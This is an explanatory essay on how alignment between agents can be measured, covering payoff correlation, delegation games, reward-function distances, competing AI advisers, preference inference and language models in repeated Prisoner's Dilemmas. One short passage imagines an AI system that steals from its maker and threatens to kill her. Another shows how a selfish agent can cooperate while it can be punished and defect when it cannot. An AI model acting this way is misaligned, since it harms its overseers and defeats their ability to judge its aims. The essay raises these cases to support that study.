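In the middle row, no single number describes Bob's incentives. If his weight is 0.5, he cooperates as long as he thinks Ann's probability of cooperating is below 2/3. To get one number, someone has to decide how much each of Ann's strategies should count. This partly answers the critic. The coefficient can describe incentives, but only for one game at a time and with an extra assumption about how Bob chooses.

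Turner did not want that assumption. He liked that the coefficient ignores Bob's utility, because he was interested in how Bob's actions affect Ann. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether Bob helps her out of kindness, by accident or for strategic reasons, though the difference matters a great deal for predicting what he will do next time.

The coefficient can also exaggerate small differences in preferences. When Ann cooperates, a Bob with a weight just below 2/3 scores 0 and one with a weight just above it scores 1, though their preferences are almost the same. The correlation is about −0.04 for both. The jump in the coefficient reflects a real difference in how Bob's choice affects Ann, since she gets 3 dollars instead of 0, but the correlation better describes what he is like.

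### Is the question ill-posed?

Several people told Turner that his question had no answer as he had asked it. If the numbers in a payoff table are utilities, as game theorists normally assume, they already reflect all the alignment between the players, and we need no extra information.

If the numbers are resources such as dollars, the table doesn't show how aligned the players are. A billionaire who doesn't care about his winnings, an altruist who wants the highest total and a malicious person who wants Ann to lose could all play the same game. They differ in how they convert the two players' dollars into utility, and they would have the same attitudes in any other game.

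This objection is correct about the correlation of −0.69. That correlation is calculated from the dollars, so it describes the experimenter's payment rule, which tends to pay one player more when it pays the other less. It would be the same whoever played, so it is a mistake to report it as the alignment of Ann and Bob. But there is still something to measure once we say what the numbers mean.

If the payoffs are utilities, the objection implies that we don't need the extra information Turner asks for, but it doesn't provide a formula. Similarly, a list of everyone's income contains all the information about income inequality, but economists still have to choose an index to summarise it. Correlation and Axelrod's index are both legitimate choices, since neither depends on the players' units, but they give different answers about whether Deadlock involves more conflict than the Prisoner's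 Dilemma. The unscaled best-total gap is not legitimate, because it compares units that the players' preferences leave arbitrary. We may also have to specify which strategies the players use, particularly when a game has several equilibria. So the question makes sense on this reading, but it doesn't have a unique answer.

If the numbers are resources, we can instead measure how a player converts them into utility. Bob's weight of 0.8 is one such measure. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) plots a player's weights on the two payoffs as a point on a circle and describes his attitude by its angle. A selfish player is at 0 degrees, one who cares equally about both payoffs is at 45, and one who cares only about the other player's payoff is at 90. A player who wants only to get ahead of the other is at −45. Bob is at about 39 degrees, whatever game he plays.

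We need both the angle and the payoff table to predict how Bob will treat Ann. At a weight of 0.5, or about 27 degrees, he cooperates or defects depending on what he expects her to do. The angle also leaves out anything he cares about besides the two payoffs. If he likes to be seen cooperating, for example, his choice will depend on who is watching.

We can also transfer resources between the players until their selfish interests agree. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) derives measures of a game from such transfers. If Ann and Bob must each give the other the same share of their winnings, cooperating becomes the dominant choice for both once that share exceeds 40%. When Ann cooperates, for example, Bob gets 3 by cooperating, but if he defects he keeps less than 60% of 5, or less than 3. The 40% measures how much the payment rule would have to change for selfish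 players to cooperate, so we can calculate it without knowing Ann's and Bob's attitudes.

Turner had a further reading in mind, on which the numbers represent how good each outcome is for each player, without assuming that players choose what is best for themselves. His critics replied that an agent can make mistakes, but that if it reliably does the opposite of what it supposedly wants, it must want something else. That argument is strong if the numbers are utilities, but it has no force if they are levels of welfare, because a Bob who acts from commitment knowingly makes his own life worse for Ann's sake. He can then be fully aligned with her even in a game where every gain in her welfare is a loss in his.

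Kosoy's coefficient suits this last reading best, because it requires only Bob's action and the effects he could have had on Ann's welfare, but those effects have to be measured correctly. Suppose Ann defects and Bob cooperates, so she gets 5 dollars instead of the 1 dollar she would have got if he had defected. His coefficient is 1 if it is calculated from her money. But if she would feel so guilty about exploiting him that her welfare is 0 in that outcome and 1 if both defect, his coefficient calculated from her welfare is 0.

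## What does a misaligned agent cost the person it acts for?

Ann might have a lawyer, an employee or a computer program play a game for her. Economists call Ann the *principal* and whoever acts for her the *agent*. Payoff correlation compares the agent's preferences with hers, and Kosoy's coefficient is a score for what the agent does, but neither shows how much she loses when the agent's preferences differ from hers. Her loss also depends on how competent the agent is and on the other players, who may be agents with principals of their own.

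*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses situations in which each principal has exactly one agent and only the agents act. It uses two payoff tables. The first gives the payoffs the agents play for, and the second gives how good each of the same outcomes is for the principals.

### Two cars and two passengers

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the autobahn or 2 for the beach road, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The passengers have their own preferences, which are given separate numbers.

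| Outcome | Cars 1, 2 | Average | Passengers 1, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| Only car 1 takes the autobahn | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Only car 2 takes the autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Taking the autobahn is the dominant choice for each car, so both take it. The passengers then average 2.5, although they could have averaged 5. Their loss is therefore 2.5, measured like the ideal proxy loss, as the best feasible result minus the actual one. (Averaging their utilities assumes that a unit means the same for both passengers.)

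The cars' best average is 4, but if each could have its own favourite outcome, they would average 6. Sourbut and colleagues call these the *maximal* and *ideal* welfare. Maximal minus ideal welfare is the best-total gap, calculated with averages instead of totals. The passengers' maximal and ideal welfare are both 5, because the same outcome is best for both.

Suppose we replace car 1 with a car that shares passenger 1's preferences. It will take the beach road when car 2 takes the autobahn, and both passengers will get their favourite outcome. If we replace car 2 instead, car 1 still takes the autobahn and the passengers' average is at most 3. So nearly all of the loss is due to car 1.

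### Alignment and capability

An agent can fail its principal because it wants the wrong thing or because it is bad at getting what it wants. A group of agents can likewise fail because their aims conflict or because they are bad at cooperating. Sourbut and colleagues define a measure for each of these, with 1 as the best score:

- *Individual alignment* is the similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's.
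- *Individual capability* is how well an agent does by its own preferences, given what the others do. It is Kosoy's coefficient with the agent's own payoff in place of the principal's.
- *Collective alignment* is the similarity between the agents' preferences and those of an imaginary agent who wants the highest total.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards their maximal welfare. If they make individual mistakes, the starting point is lower.

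The cars' only equilibrium has an average of 3, and their maximal welfare is 4. Their collective capability is therefore 0 if both take the autobahn, and 1 if they arrange for one of them to take the beach road. The definition doesn't depend on whether they arrange this through promises, messages or a shared convention.

Collective capability matters even when each principal has perfect control of their agent. If Ann and Bob send perfectly aligned and capable agents to play the original Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents defect, and the principals get 1 each instead of 3. Agents that want almost the same thing can also do badly. Sourbut and colleagues use the Traveller's Dilemma, in which the players receive nearly equal payoffs in every outcome but each gains a little by undercutting the other. The only equilibrium is close to the worst outcome for both. As the number of actions grows, collective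 alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the whole range of possible welfare.

Cooperation between misaligned agents may not help their principals much either. The cars reach their best average of 4 whichever car goes to the beach, but the passengers average 5 if car 1 goes and only 3 if car 2 does.

### The distance between two utility functions

To measure individual alignment, we must first remove the arbitrary zero and unit from each utility function. Sourbut and colleagues allow several ways to do this. In their experiments, they subtract the average utility and divide by the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Here is the calculation for car 1 and its passenger, with the outcomes in the same order as before.

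| Step | Car 1 | Passenger 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 3, 6, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 3 |
| Subtract the average | 0.25, 3.25, −0.75, −2.75 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Find the norm | 4.33 | 1.41 |
| Divide by the norm | 0.06, 0.75, −0.17, −0.64 | −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0 |

We then subtract one normalised list from the other and take the norm of the difference, which is 1.53. This distance ranges from 0 for identical preferences to 2 for opposite ones. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance, which gives 0.24 for car 1. The same steps give 0.90 for car 2.

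This is payoff correlation on a different scale. Each normalised list has a norm of 1, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the correlation *r*. The squared distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2*r*, and

individual alignment = 1 − √(2 − 2*r*)/2 = 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2).

A high score on the new scale requires almost perfectly correlated preferences. Unrelated preferences score 0.29, a correlation of 0.5 scores 0.5, and a score of 0.9 requires a correlation of 0.98.

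Suppose Bob is Ann's agent in the original game. The correlation between her money and his is −0.69, so his alignment with her is about 0.08. If he gives her money a weight of 0.8, the correlation between her money and his utility is 0.14 and his alignment rises to about 0.35. That is barely more than the score for unrelated preferences, even though he now always does what is best for her.

Bob's score is low because the measure compares his preferences with Ann's over all pairs of outcomes, including pairs he never chooses between. The four outcomes make six pairs, and Ann and Bob agree about three of them. Two of those three are the choices Bob actually faces, since both prefer that he cooperate whether Ann cooperates or defects. All three disagreements are about pairs in which Ann's move changes. For example, Bob would rather exploit Ann than be exploited by her, but he never chooses between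 those two outcomes.

Sourbut and colleagues considered giving more weight to the outcomes that players would reach, but decided against it because those outcomes depend on the agents' capabilities, which they wanted to measure separately. Their choice makes sense for predicting what Bob would do in other games. But his score of 0.35 is a poor guide to how much Ann loses because of him in this game, since she loses nothing.

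Collective alignment uses the same kind of distance but gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences, where strength is the norm before we divide by it. The cars score 0.35 and the passengers 0.625. The passengers share a favourite outcome, but they score well below 1 because they disagree about the others. If two players' preferences are equally strong, collective alignment is also 1 − √((1 − *r*)/2), where *r* is now the correlation between the two players. It therefore can't distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock any better than correlation can.

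### A limit on the loss

Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem is that the principals' loss can't exceed the sum of four terms. The last column gives each term's value for the two cars.

| Source of loss | Term | Two cars |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | (4*K*/*n*) × sum of *m* × (1 − individual alignment) | 3.01 |
| Individual mistakes | *r*\* × (*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) | 0 |
| Failure to cooperate | *r*\* × (1 − collective capability) × (*w*\* − *w*₀) | 0.65 |
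| Mismatched scales | *R* | 0.65 |

In the first term, *n* is the number of principals and *m* is the strength of each one's preferences, so misalignment matters more when the principal has more at stake. *K* is a constant that depends on the norm, and for the Euclidean norm *K* = 1 is always large enough. In the next two terms, *w*\* is the agents' maximal welfare, *w*₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and *w*ₑ is the lowest welfare their individual mistakes could lead to. The multiplier *r*\* converts the agents' units into the principals'. It lies between the smallest and largest ratios of a principal's strength of preference to its agent's, which are 0.33 and 0.98 here. The table uses *r*\* = 0.65. *R* is a remainder that can arise when these ratios differ.

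The cars make no individual mistakes, so the second term is zero. In other games, even small mistakes can make this term large. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives every player the ideal result, but in which slightly imperfect players can end up close to the worst result.

The terms for the two cars add up to a limit of about 4.3, while the actual loss is 2.5. The limit is correct but useless here, because the passengers' average can't fall below 1.5, so their loss can't exceed 3.5. Even the smallest value of *K* that works for four outcomes, about 0.87, gives a limit of 3.9. The theorem is more useful for identifying possible sources of loss than for estimating its size.

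### Perfect agents with mismatched scales

Even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, and the agents cooperate perfectly, the principals may not get their best total. Suppose Ann and Bob each send a program to play the original game. The utility of Bob's program is his dollars, and the utility of Ann's program is ten times her dollars. Both programs are perfectly aligned, but, as before, multiplying Ann's payoffs by ten makes the sum of utilities highest when she exploits Bob. If the programs cooperate to maximise that sum, they choose that outcome, and the principals get 5 dollars in total instead of 6.

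Perfect agents do guarantee a *Pareto-optimal* result, one that can't be improved for any principal without making another worse off. They also guarantee the best total if the ratio between the principal's utility scale and the agent's is the same for every principal-agent pair. The difficulty is the familiar one of comparing utilities between people, but here the agents make the comparison, and they may make it differently from how their principals would.

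Two programs may have no welfare at all, but Sourbut and colleagues argue that we can still add up their utilities, because the sum needn't represent anything good for the agents. If agents settle on a Pareto-optimal outcome, we can describe them as maximising some weighted sum of their utilities, whatever led them to it. The weights might reflect their principals' instructions or the rates at which they can exchange goods. On this view, whether the scales match depends on how the agents bargain, so we can't tell by examining each agent's preferences separately.

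The paper concludes that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The example of Ann's and Bob's programs shows that it is sufficient only if the scales also match. Not every problem has to be solved in every game, either. Replacing car 1 was enough to give both passengers their favourite outcome, although car 2 was still slightly misaligned and the cars' interests still conflicted.

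### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory by generating random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step, and recorded the principals' average welfare over the strategies those measures allowed. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment affected welfare more than capability did, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held in further tests with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the theoretical limit was looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

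These tests excluded randomised strategies because no available method could find all the approximate equilibria of larger games. They also used random utilities, adjusted to give the required alignment. Real conflicts have more structure. For instance, two drivers who want the same empty road disagree in a systematic way. The relative importance of alignment and capability could therefore be quite different in practice.

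In a second experiment, the researchers generated 100 games with up to 10,000 outcomes each and tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play. They could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability. To estimate alignment, they compared the agent's and principal's utilities in the sampled outcomes. To estimate capability, they also needed to know what the agents could have achieved but didn't.

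Their method requires observations of the agents acting both alone and together, and assumes that no utility is negative. It estimates collective capability by dividing the lowest average welfare the agents reach together by the highest. This estimate is an upper limit, and it is informative only if the agents' behaviour varies enough. For example, if both cars take the autobahn every time, the lowest and highest averages are both 3, so the estimate is 1, although the cars' collective capability is 0. The experiment also gave the observer both players' utilities for every sampled outcome, which an actual principal would rarely have.

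### Optimising the wrong reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, face a similar problem with a single agent. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step a system can take, where a step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Researchers often have to learn this function from human choices or demonstrations, and they want to know how much they would lose by training a system on the learned function instead of the true one.

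Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training a system and watching what it does can be a misleading test of its reward function. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B third. The system will go to A and appear perfectly aligned. If A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite. A bad result can also mislead, because the training may have failed even though the reward function was right.

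The EPIC distance compares reward functions directly. It first removes differences that never affect which policies are best. For example, a designer might give a robot points for moving closer to a door and take them away when it moves back. Over a long run, these points depend only on where the robot started, so they don't change what it should do. EPIC then calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted functions over a chosen distribution of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − *ρ*)/2). This has the same form as 1 minus individual alignment, with steps in place of outcomes.

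If a system follows the best policy for the wrong reward function, its loss by the true one is at most

16*K* × (size of the true rewards) × EPIC distance / (1 − *γ*),

where *γ* is the factor by which the system discounts rewards at each successive step. *K* is a new constant, which depends on how well the chosen distribution covers the steps that the best policies would take. If it leaves out a step that they take, there is no guarantee. When the distribution covers all steps equally, *K* can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states, 4 actions and *γ* = 0.95, the factor in front of the reward size could be 12.8 million. The loss does go to zero as the distance does, but the distance may have to be tiny before the formula guarantees anything useful.

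Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC compares the loss with the wrong thing. If the largest rewards are for steps that can't occur in the actual environment, a loss can be tiny compared with the size of the rewards and still be everything the system could have gained. Their own distances, called STARC metrics, take account of how actions change the environment. They remove every difference that doesn't affect the ranking of policies there, then normalise the two functions and compare them. Suppose the wrong reward function ranks one policy at least as high as another. Switching to that policy then costs, by the true function, at most

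*U* × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst) × STARC distance,

where *U* is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. Some switch that the wrong function allows also costs at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

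| | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on how actions change the environment | No | Yes |
| Policies that the upper limit covers | The best policy for each function | Any two policies |
| Loss measured against | Size of the true rewards | Range from the worst policy to the best |
| Lower limit on the worst-case loss | No | Yes |

The difference in the first row explains the difference in the last. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower limit for every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference, so optimising the wrong reward loses nothing. Skalse and colleagues obtain their lower limit by fixing the environment. A developer who doesn't know where a system will operate may still prefer EPIC's guarantee, which is weaker but applies to more environments. But STARC's guarantee covers any two policies, which is an important advantage because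 training rarely finds the exact best policy.

Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same norms. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distances by sampling. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but two functions whose true distance was 0 were estimated to be about 0.9 apart. They limited their theorems to finite environments and left situations with several agents to future work.

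### When other players respond

With several agents, a misaligned agent can even benefit its principal. Suppose Ann and Bob each send an agent to negotiate. If both agents yield, each principal gets 3. If only one insists, its principal gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both insist, the principals get nothing. Ann's agent likes a fight and would rather see the talks collapse than yield while Bob's agent insists, so it always insists. If Bob's agent shares Bob's preferences and knows that Ann's agent will insist, it yields, and Ann gets 4, the most she can get. If Ann's agent had shared her preferences, it might have been the one to yield. Economists call choosing an agent for such effects *strategic delegation*. Sourbut and colleagues leave it aside.

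Ann can also benefit from misaligned agents that compete with one another, as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first released in 2025. In their model, a user takes advice from several AI systems that know things she doesn't, then decides for herself. Each adviser has its own preferences about what she does. The key condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant, is within *ε* of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world.

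Their example is a doctor whose AI advisers each want good treatment but also favour one company's drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, each favoured by one adviser, and an adviser's utility is the treatment's value plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes the drug it favours. The average of the two advisers' utilities is then the treatment's value plus 0.15, whichever drug she prescribes. Subtracting 0.15 gives the doctor's utility exactly, so *ε* is 0, although neither adviser is well aligned with her. If there is also a third drug that no adviser favours, the average undervalues it by 0.15 relative to the others. The best constant to subtract is then 0.075, which leaves the average off by 0.075 for every drug, so *ε* is 0.075.

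Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria of the game between the advisers:

1. If a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user which action is best, and the condition holds exactly, she does as well by consulting all the misaligned ones.
2. If she reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness, she does nearly as well under a weaker assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach her.
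3. If she tests all the advisers and then relies only on the one that benefits her most, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about what the advisers know.

To see why the last result holds, suppose the user gets much less utility than a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. Any adviser could win her over by offering perfectly aligned advice. This would raise her utility and, because her utility is close to a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities, it would also raise at least one adviser's utility. That adviser would switch, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium without randomising, this argument limits her loss to 2*ε*, or 0.15 for the doctor with three drugs.

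To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a human's values. They produced 100 "advisers" by rewording the prompt. The best weighted combination of advisers matched the original judgements substantially better than any single adviser. They found the same with film ratings and answers to opinion surveys. A combination can always match the best single adviser by giving that adviser all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. They also simulated competition in a simplified version of the game, and the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

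The guarantee depends on the advisers competing. In equilibrium, no adviser can do better by acting alone, but the drug companies might do better by agreeing to recommend one another's products. The advisers' faults also have to differ. If both of the doctor's advisers favoured the same drug by 0.3, every weighted average of their utilities would also favour it by 0.3, and neither adviser would gain by correcting the other.

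## Can alignment be inferred from payoffs or behaviour?

The doctor's two advisers gave her good advice because they were competing for her trust, although neither was well aligned with her. Ann could similarly misjudge Bob if they play more than once, because a selfish Bob may cooperate just to stay on good terms with her.

Suppose they repeat the original game without end. Ann cooperates until Bob defects, and from then on she always defects. Bob cares only about his own money and gives each round *δ* times the weight of the round before, either because he is impatient or because the game might stop. If he always cooperates, the game is worth

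3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3/(1 − *δ*)

to him. If he defects now, he gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both values by 1 − *δ* shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, or *δ* ≥ 1/2.

Now suppose Bob knows that the tenth round is the last, and Ann sticks to her plan. Delaying defection by a round costs him 2 dollars now but earns him 4 more in the next round, when he gets 5 instead of 1. He gains by waiting if 4*δ* > 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. In the tenth round, he can defect without being punished later. A patient, selfish Bob therefore cooperates nine times and then defects, while a Bob who gives Ann's money a weight of 0.8 cooperates all ten times. An observer who sees only the first nine rounds can't tell them apart. The selfish Bob would also defect earlier if Ann could no longer punish him.

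### Does cooperation under threat count?

One reply to Turner was that cooperation that depends on the other player's power is not alignment. Suppose an AI system can steal from its maker, and each time it does, it gains 2 and she loses 10. She doesn't dare steal from it because the system would kill her. Then she becomes as powerful as the system, and each can rob the other on the same terms. They are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if both reason in a way that leads to mutual cooperation, the system stops stealing. Only her power has changed, so it would be odd to say the system has become aligned with her.

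If only the effect on Ann counts, as it did for Turner, both Bobs serve her equally well in the first nine rounds, and Kosoy's coefficient is 1 for each. But that score predicts the tenth round poorly, so Ann needs to know which Bob she is dealing with before she gives him control of her savings.

### Aims and mistakes

More observation would help Ann if she could assume that Bob is good at getting what he wants. Without that assumption, she couldn't infer what he wants even from complete knowledge of his behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all his biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any behaviour and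 any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

All five of these Bobs cooperate every time:

| What Bob wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| More money for himself and Ann | He does what serves this aim best |
| Nothing | He cooperates automatically |
| To cooperate, for its own sake | He takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not to cooperate | He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
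| Less money for himself and Ann | He does what serves this aim worst |

Only the first description seems sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three "degenerate". The last reverses both the aim and the planner of the first, so the two reversals cancel out. The choice matters to anyone who wants to help Bob because, without further assumptions, whatever a helper does is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits Bob's behaviour.

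Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that reproduces Bob's behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the degenerate descriptions, so these are always close to the simplest. A sensible description needs more detail because it has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it may have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the aim and the planner in a sensible description also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a sensible account of Bob from its opposite.

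One critic objected that this argument would also prevent physicists from finding the laws of nature, because "The universe began as a void, and then everything we have observed happened" is a degenerate theory too. The critic added that a sensible description could be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce a person's behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reply by one of the original authors, argues that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for prediction, but two accounts of Bob's preferences are not interchangeable for someone who wants to satisfy them. The critic is right that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible descriptions are more complex than degenerate ones. But even if the conjecture is false, the reversed description is still almost as simple as the sensible one.

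### Which assumptions help?

People judge each other's aims all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

A common assumption is that people make random mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the utility he gains by cooperating and *T* measures how erratic he is. If he weights Ann's money by *w*, then *d* is 3*w* − 2 when she cooperates and 4*w* − 1 when she defects. We observe that he cooperates 73% of the time when he knows she has cooperated. Each row of the table fits this observation.

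| Weight *w* | Noise *T* | Cooperates if Ann has cooperated | Cooperates if Ann has defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 73% | 85% |

We can tell which row is right by observing him when Ann has defected, but only because we have assumed that he likes money, that his mistakes are random and that he is equally erratic in both situations.

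*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the general problem by counting unknowns. With *S* situations and *A* actions, there are *S* × *A* rewards to find, but behaviour provides only *S* × (*A* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to 1. If we fix one reward in each situation, we can find the rest, provided that we already know what the person expects her actions to lead to and how she weighs the future. Alternatively, we can assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. A tennis player presumably wants to win, so her choice of serves can reveal what she thinks each serve will achieve.

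Perfect rationality is a stronger assumption, but it still leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, that rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and that the same behaviour may be optimal for two quite different rewards. Watching a rational agent in enough environments removes the third ambiguity. But the assumption of rationality may be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before that model leads to false conclusions about the reward.

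We could also look at how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These aims are opposites, but we could tell them apart by checking whether her reasoning estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner. To do that, we would need to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is much harder for a brain than for a program with clearly named variables.

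### Designs that separate motives

Experimenters can also change the situation so that different motives lead to different choices. The table compares three versions of Bob, all of whom expect Ann to cooperate. The first is selfish and patient. The second cares about his own money but would pay up to 3 dollars to be seen cooperating. The third gives Ann's money a weight of 0.8.

| Situation | Selfish Bob | Bob who likes to be seen | Bob who cares about Ann |
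|---|---|---|---|
| Endless game, Ann punishes defection | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Last round, others watching | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Last round, nobody watching | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| The same, but defecting pays 6 | Defects | Defects | Defects |

The third Bob cooperates only while defecting pays less than 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 dollars, so raising the stakes in the last row helps to measure his concern. It doesn't show that he was selfish.

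Letting one person divide money while the other has no say, as Andreoni and Miller did, removes the fear of punishment. Psychologists use such choices to measure *social value orientation*, the weight a person gives to other people's results. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test with six main items, each a line of possible divisions. On one line, the subject keeps any amount *x* between 50 and 100, and the other person gets 150 − *x*. The score is the angle

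arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61.4 degrees. Murphy and colleagues call people altruistic if they score above about 57 degrees, prosocial between 22 and 57, individualistic between −12 and 22, and competitive below −12.

The slider's scores are fairly stable. When 46 people repeated the test after a week, their two scores correlated at 0.915, and 41 of them stayed in the same category. An older test that also yields an angle had a correlation of only 0.6 over two weeks. The slider's scores vary more over longer periods. Among 495 people who took it monthly for half a year, the correlations between months were at least 0.66.

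*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* also reports that the slider has the highest retest reliability of the three tests it compares, but that it classifies random answers unevenly. We can see why by calculating the score of someone who marks the middle of every line. It is 22.6 degrees, just inside the prosocial range and far from the altruistic and competitive ones.

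Stable scores can still predict choices poorly. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 other people take the test and then play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between score and cooperation was 0.239, so the scores explained only about 6% of the variation in choices, perhaps partly because a prosocial player can defect if they expect the other player to defect. The test also fails to distinguish some preferences that lead to different choices in Ann and Bob's game. If Bob's utility is his own money plus *w* times the other person's, any *w* between 3/7 and 1 leads to the same six answers and a score of 37.1 degrees. But when Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates only if *w* is above 2/3.

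### Language models in payoff games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's, in points, and Affonso told the models in the prompt that it would last ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in this and similar games.

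| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like the patient, selfish Bob. It still cooperated more than half the time in round 9, then stopped completely. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not tend to reason backward from the last round. Claude's behaviour is closer to that of the Bob with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, who cooperates when Ann cooperates and defects when she defects. It doesn't fit a Bob who puts a weight of 0.8 on Ann's money, because that Bob cooperates even when she defects.

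If Claude responded as usual in round 10, we would expect it to cooperate 57% of the time if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Its drop to 57% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it treated the last round differently.

The evidence about individual models is thin. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played each combination of game and opponent only once, and their opponents were fixed programs. The points were worth nothing to anyone, so cooperating didn't show that a model would sacrifice anything for someone else. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 in total but 54,560 in one of its two parts. Newer models have replaced those in the table, and Affonso found large changes between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano.

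What cooperation shows depends on what players know about when the game will end, because a selfish player who thinks it may well continue has good reason to cooperate. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses the same payoffs for 15 rounds, but the prompts don't reveal when the game will end. Models cooperated in 89 to 95% of their valid responses, right up to the last round. The first version of the paper described this as a departure from selfish play, a mistake the second version corrects.

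Defection is ambiguous too. According to *SODE* (2026), reasoning models often calculate the expected payoff of a single round and defect. Their defection may reflect a short planning horizon rather than selfishness.

A more basic problem is that models respond to changes that shouldn't matter, such as multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), this rescaling substantially changed how often five models cooperated, often in opposite directions. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated *more* if the prompt gave them a selfish persona than if it gave them a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. The points in the prompt are therefore not the models' utilities, and a cooperation rate from one version of the game is not a fixed trait of the model.

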